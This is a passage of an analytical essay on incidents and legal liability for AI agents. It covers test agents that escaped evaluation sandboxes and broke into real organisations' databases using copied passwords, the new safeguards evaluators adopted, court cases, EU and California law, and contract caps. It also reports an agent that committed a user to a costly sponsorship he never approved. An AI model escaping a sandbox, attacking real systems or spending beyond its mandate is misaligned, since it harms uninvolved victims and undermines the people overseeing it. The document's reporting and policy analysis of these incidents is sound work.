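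Most organisations can't count on detecting a break-in themselves. Neither of the two that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. In one case, a model had copied passwords and got into a database of real customer records, and the organisation had no reason to change the passwords because it didn't know they had been stolen.

Anthropic missed its fourth case at first because it overlooked some records in its July search. It then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of tests and training, and found no other cases as serious. Few evaluators have the resources for a search that large, which is another reason to check the connection before the test.

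It is often unclear who contacted the victims. Anthropic says that it notified the organisations in its own cases. For the other tests, Irregular says it "ensured" that the affected parties were notified, and OpenAI says those parties know. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, told reporters Google had ensured the same for the three companies in its case. When two companies each say they ensured that a victim was notified, each may have relied on the other to do it. The Record wrote that Irregular hadn't said whether victims had been notified. Irregular's post says they had been, but it doesn't give a date or name the company that contacted them.

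Google's incident also raised the question of whether a developer must tell the public when an incident occurs. Google confirmed it on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities.

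Google reasonably argues that victims need the information most, because they have to secure their systems. But public announcements also did a lot of good that summer. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July helped OpenAI identify its agents as the attackers. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about the second break-in. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the first break-in, it might have learned of the second much later.

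### The duties that companies have taken on since

Anthropic has gone furthest in turning the lessons into specific duties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, above all those run by outsiders. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these practices:

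- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the settings before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it has none.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions rather than as facts about the environment.
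- Monitor the agent live, and end the test if it goes beyond what is allowed.

These are good duties because each is narrow and belongs to the evaluator, but the list doesn't require the evaluator to hand over any evidence. Before each run, the evaluator could send Anthropic a dated record of a failed attempt to reach the internet from every test machine. Anthropic could check these records automatically and refuse access to the model until they arrived. This wouldn't catch an agent that finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox, as OpenAI's did, so live monitoring would still be necessary.

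The other organisations have been less specific. OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers, and to set up clearer procedures for reporting incidents. AISI will have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, and it is introducing live monitoring. Irregular plans to agree more clearly with its customers on each test's set-up and to recheck its invented names before every run. Woodward criticised Irregular for giving no dates, naming nobody responsible for the repairs and providing no criteria that outsiders could use to check them.

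METR wants AI companies to conduct in-depth investigations of the worst incidents, led or reviewed by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving and wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR would probably do some of this work itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its case is strong because Anthropic's first explanation lasted less than two months. Anthropic has since given METR eight weeks and access to a wide range of records, and has allowed employees to share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

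It is still unclear who must warn victims. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that other organisations may have no process for notifying outsiders affected by their agents. Anthropic's list for evaluators doesn't include such a process, and the incident reports that the EU AI Act requires go to companies and authorities, not to victims.

When the evaluator runs the environment, it is the best choice to notify the victim of a break-in, because its network records show which systems the agent reached. But reporting a break-in embarrasses both the evaluator and its paying customer. The developer should therefore have a separate duty to tell the evaluator what it finds in the model's records, and to contact the victim itself if the evaluator hasn't done so within, say, three days. Anthropic was still trying to reach its third organisation three days after its first attempt, so the contract should set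 out both duties before the test begins and name whom to call if the victim doesn't answer.

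## Liability when a duty was not met

A victim who knows whose AI harmed her still has to seek compensation, usually by suing for negligence or under product liability. If several companies were at fault, joint and several liability may affect how much she can collect.

A company is liable for negligence if it owed the victim reasonable care, didn't take it, and harmed her as a result. The victim normally has to prove all of this, so she needs evidence of what the company did or failed to do.

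Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. The victim has to prove the defect, but in many legal systems she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

If several parties are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect her whole loss from any one of them. Whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares.

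Suppose a refund agent leaks customers' addresses and causes losses of $100,000. A court finds the agent builder 70% responsible and the shop 30%.

| Rule | Builder can pay | Builder is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | Victims get $100,000; shop pays $30,000 | Victims get $30,000; shop pays $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Victims get $100,000; shop pays $30,000 in the end | Victims get $100,000; shop pays $100,000 |

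Joint and several liability matters only when a liable party can't pay or isn't in court. Either the shop or its customers must then bear the missing $70,000, and there is a good case for choosing the shop, because it picked the builder. The case is much weaker if the shop was only 1% responsible. Many US states therefore restrict the rule, for example by applying it only to defendants who bear most of the fault.

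### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied within the 90 days. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

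In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), who decided the case for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. He also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The airline told reporters that it would comply and considered the matter closed.

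The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and relied on contract terms without producing them. Because the claim was for negligence, a deployer with records of careful testing might do better. The tribunal didn't mention who built the chatbot. A deployer in Air Canada's position could still try to recover the money from its supplier, if their contract allowed it.

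### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it isn't the employer and doesn't make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024, a federal court in California let the main claims proceed. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a company can be liable as an employer if employers delegate to it functions that they traditionally perform themselves. Such a company is legally an "agent", meaning that it acts on another's behalf, whether or not its software is an AI agent. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*,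 it mattered that the software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some candidates, rather than mechanically applying each employer's criteria. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of "disparate impact", which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join the case against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 did. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that in June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps to screen out people with disabilities. In September, the applicants asked her to certify a class that could include millions of people.

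Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). It argues that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications. The applicants say Workday used the same screening technology across its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin plans a hearing on the class in March 2027.

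No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the rulings so far mostly concern what the applicants may try to prove. Workday's point about configurations is reasonable, because a tool could disadvantage older applicants at one employer but not at another. But if Lin accepts it, applicants would have to sue one by one, and very few could afford the statistical evidence for a claim about a single job. Workday has also argued that the federal age law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree.

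If courts uphold the agency theory, employers and vendors can both be liable for the same screening. An employer that buys a screening tool shouldn't assume that the vendor's liability replaces its own.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

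Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Reuters (2025) reported that Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million and that McGee wouldn't pay his share because he wasn't a defendant. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says he had already settled separately. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed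 up to $86.4 million more, less any credit for that settlement.

The victims were bystanders, which made a great difference. According to Marquette University Law School, if a driver who was 67% at fault had sued, most states would have awarded nothing.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict against Tesla in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and on 9 November 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). Florida's attorney general supports Tesla. If the court doesn't reverse the verdict, he wants it to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

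Business groups and insurers opposed the verdict in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash and that punishing a company that adds one safety feature for not adding others is an "innovation tax". Their argument has some force for automatic braking, because braking for hazards outside the lane could also cause false alarms. It is less convincing for driver cameras and map limits, because Cadillac had sold a driver-assistance system with both since 2017. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways but deliberately let drivers use it elsewhere, according to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025).

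An agent builder could make the same mistake. If it knows its agent is reliable only for refunds under $50, enforcing that limit in the software is safer than mentioning it in the manual.

The case also depended on who held the evidence. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist, and that the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Most people harmed by a faulty AI agent couldn't count on a researcher to recover missing logs.

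The jury gave the manufacturer a substantial share of the blame, whereas prosecutors charged only the safety driver after the Tempe crash. But none of the three cases is a judgment about an AI agent that planned several steps and carried them out with tools, so lawyers have to reason from cases about a chatbot, a screening tool and a car.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, an argument much like Air Canada's.

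If a customer sues the shop over a leaked address, the shop can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it still has most other defences. For example, it can argue that the leak came from elsewhere, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the agent builder was mostly to blame.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent decided by itself, but they may still be able to argue that they couldn't have known what it would do. With an unpredictable agent the two arguments are very close, so the second could bring back much of what the law excludes. Courts would have to ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Almost any builder can foresee that an agent with access to customers' records might reveal some of them, even if nobody could predict the exact message. AB 316 also doesn't determine how the developer, builder and shop should divide the loss.

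### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further for some kinds of harm with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products. Each member state must write the directive into its own law.

Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. Suppose an agent that manages medicines doubles a patient's dose and injures her.

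| Company | Can the patient sue it as a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Agent builder | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Model developer | Yes, if the builder integrated its model and a defect in the model made the agent defective |
| Pharmacy that offers the agent under its own name | Yes |
| Pharmacy that uses the agent under the builder's name | Generally not, though it may be liable for negligence |
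| Company that substantially modifies the agent and then supplies it | Yes, except for defects in parts its changes didn't affect |
| Volunteers who release free open-source software outside any business | No, but a company that builds the software into its product is liable |

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so she could collect the full compensation from the model developer if the builder had gone bankrupt. They can't use a contract to limit what they owe her.

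The directive takes its definition of "substantial modification" from product safety law, so the AI Act's test may also apply. Where that law sets no test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. An update or an AI system's continued learning can be a substantial modification. If the manufacturer controls the updates, it remains liable for defects they introduce, even if the product was safe when sold.

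The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, which would help if it consisted of long technical logs.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

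- The company failed to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, so thorough test records would put it in a much better position.

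These rules give companies a strong reason to keep evidence, because a missing log can now count against them. But the second presumption will have less effect in cases involving agents until the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply in December 2027.

The directive's greatest limit is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so the customer whose refund went to a stranger couldn't use it, and neither could a rejected job applicant. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Victims of these excluded harms will mostly depend on contracts and national law.

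### How contracts move the loss

A court can make the shop pay a customer, but the shop's contracts determine how much it gets back from its suppliers. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims against the other party. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other.

The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 were similar on the main points:

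| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer covers | Claims that its services infringe intellectual property | Claims that its services or their outputs infringe intellectual property |
| What the customer covers | Claims about its content, its applications, and uses that break the terms | Claims about its inputs and uses that break the rules |
| General cap | Fees paid over 12 months | Fees paid over 12 months |

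Both sets of terms had exceptions, and large customers can negotiate their own. Developers revise their terms often, so a builder should check the version in its contract. The standard indemnities covered claims such as copyright infringement, but not claims over wrong refunds or leaked addresses. OpenAI's customers also had to cover claims about their own applications, which for an agent builder could mean almost any claim about the agent.

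Suppose a builder has 200 customers like the shop, each paying $6,000 a year. The builder pays the model developer $200,000 a year, and all the contracts cap liability at a year's fees. A faulty model update then costs each shop $200,000 in claims from its own customers.

If only one shop suffers the loss, it recovers at most $6,000 from the builder and bears the other $194,000. If all 200 shops do, they lose $40 million in total. The builder then owes them $1.2 million, which equals its annual revenue, and can recover only $200,000 of that from the developer. The shops bear the remaining $38.8 million even if the builder can pay everything it owes.

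So a deployer can be left with a risk it can't control. The developer caused the fault and was the only one who could fix it, yet it pays 0.5% of the loss. The economics of shared losses suggests that this gives the developer little reason to spend more on preventing the next fault, although it might still fear losing customers.

One reasonable argument for caps is that a developer charging a few cents per request can't know whether a customer is refunding kettles or transferring millions. The shop knows what it could lose and can limit what the agent may do. This argument is much weaker for faults that the shop could not have prevented with any setting. A fairer contract would set a higher cap, perhaps ten times the yearly fees, if one of the developer's stated guarantees was false.

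Small shops are unlikely to get such a term on their own. They could buy from a builder that carries insurance, or insure themselves. *Acting with AI* notes that insurers have begun to offer AI liability cover, including a policy for small businesses announced in March 2026. A shop should check whether its policy covers an agent's mistakes and whether the insurer requires particular limits on the agent. Insurance would pay for the loss without giving the shop any control over the model.

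### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* proposes that courts judge developers by whether they built certain safeguards into their agents. Under this "Reasonable Agent Standard", an agent should:

1. describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it
2. show its sources and how uncertain it is when someone might rely on its advice
3. check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal
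4. keep records that nobody can secretly alter

The proposal applies these duties to a case from March 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the goal but not this way of reaching it, so under the proposal he generally wouldn't be at fault. The developer, tool provider or deployer might be at fault if the agent had no spending limit and didn't have to ask first.

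This follows the rule that a client usually isn't liable for how an independent contractor does a job. The comparison is limited because an AI agent, unlike a human contractor, can't be sued. Some company has to be the party that can be sued instead, and the proposal doesn't specify which one. If the agent abandons the user's goal altogether, the proposal would make the developer strictly liable.

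The strongest objection to this standard is that people approve requests without checking them, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. A company could add a confirmation screen, let most harmful actions through, and then point to the user's approval. The standard would then protect the company and leave the user to take the blame for the system's failure, a position known as the "moral crumple zone". *Acting with AI* acknowledges that users may become used to confirmations and that nobody has yet tested the standard in experiments or against court decisions.

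This is a serious problem for the first duty, but it doesn't defeat the whole proposal. A spending limit of 500 francs would have stopped the sponsorship even while the man was asleep. Courts should give companies credit for limits that work without anyone's attention, and for confirmation screens only if the company has measured how often users catch bad actions.

The duty to keep records is the most useful part. *Acting with AI* recommends that courts count missing or selective logs against the company that controlled them, much as the EU's directive does when a company withholds evidence. Without this rule, a company could improve its chances in court by recording less.

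### Strict liability for developers

The other proposal is to make developers pay for harm from their AI whether or not they were careless. *Acting with AI* cites the legal scholar David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that this may be the only stable way to allocate liability for advanced AI. A victim wouldn't have to work out why a model made a mistake, and the developer could spread the cost across millions of customers.

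The strongest objection to making the developer pay for all losses is that deployers would have less reason to be careful. Suppose a shop could save $10,000 a year in staff time by removing its AI agent's $50 limit on refunds, which would cause its customers an extra $30,000 in expected losses. If the shop has to pay for those losses, it keeps the limit. If the developer pays, the shop removes the limit, and the shop and developer together are $20,000 worse off. The developer could forbid such settings, but it may have no way to see how thousands of shops configure their agents.

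The developer could instead pay the victim first and then recover the money from a shop that used unsafe settings. This restores the shop's reason to be careful without making the victim wait for the companies to resolve their dispute. It requires good logs and works only if the shop can pay.

Recovery is much harder with openly released models, where strict liability could leave the developer paying for harm caused by strangers' changes. A rule on substantial modification would help, but only if investigators can identify who made the change.

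Strict liability fits the company that sells the finished agent better than it fits every model developer. The seller has a contract with the deployer, can set limits in the software, and can usually see which tools the agent uses. It could pay injured outsiders first, then recover the money from a developer whose guarantee was false or a deployer that ignored the seller's instructions. The Reasonable Agent Standard would be more useful for later dividing the loss among the companies than for deciding whether the victim gets paid.

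An agent builder with three employees may be unable to pay a large claim, so making it strictly liable would achieve little unless the law also required it to carry insurance.
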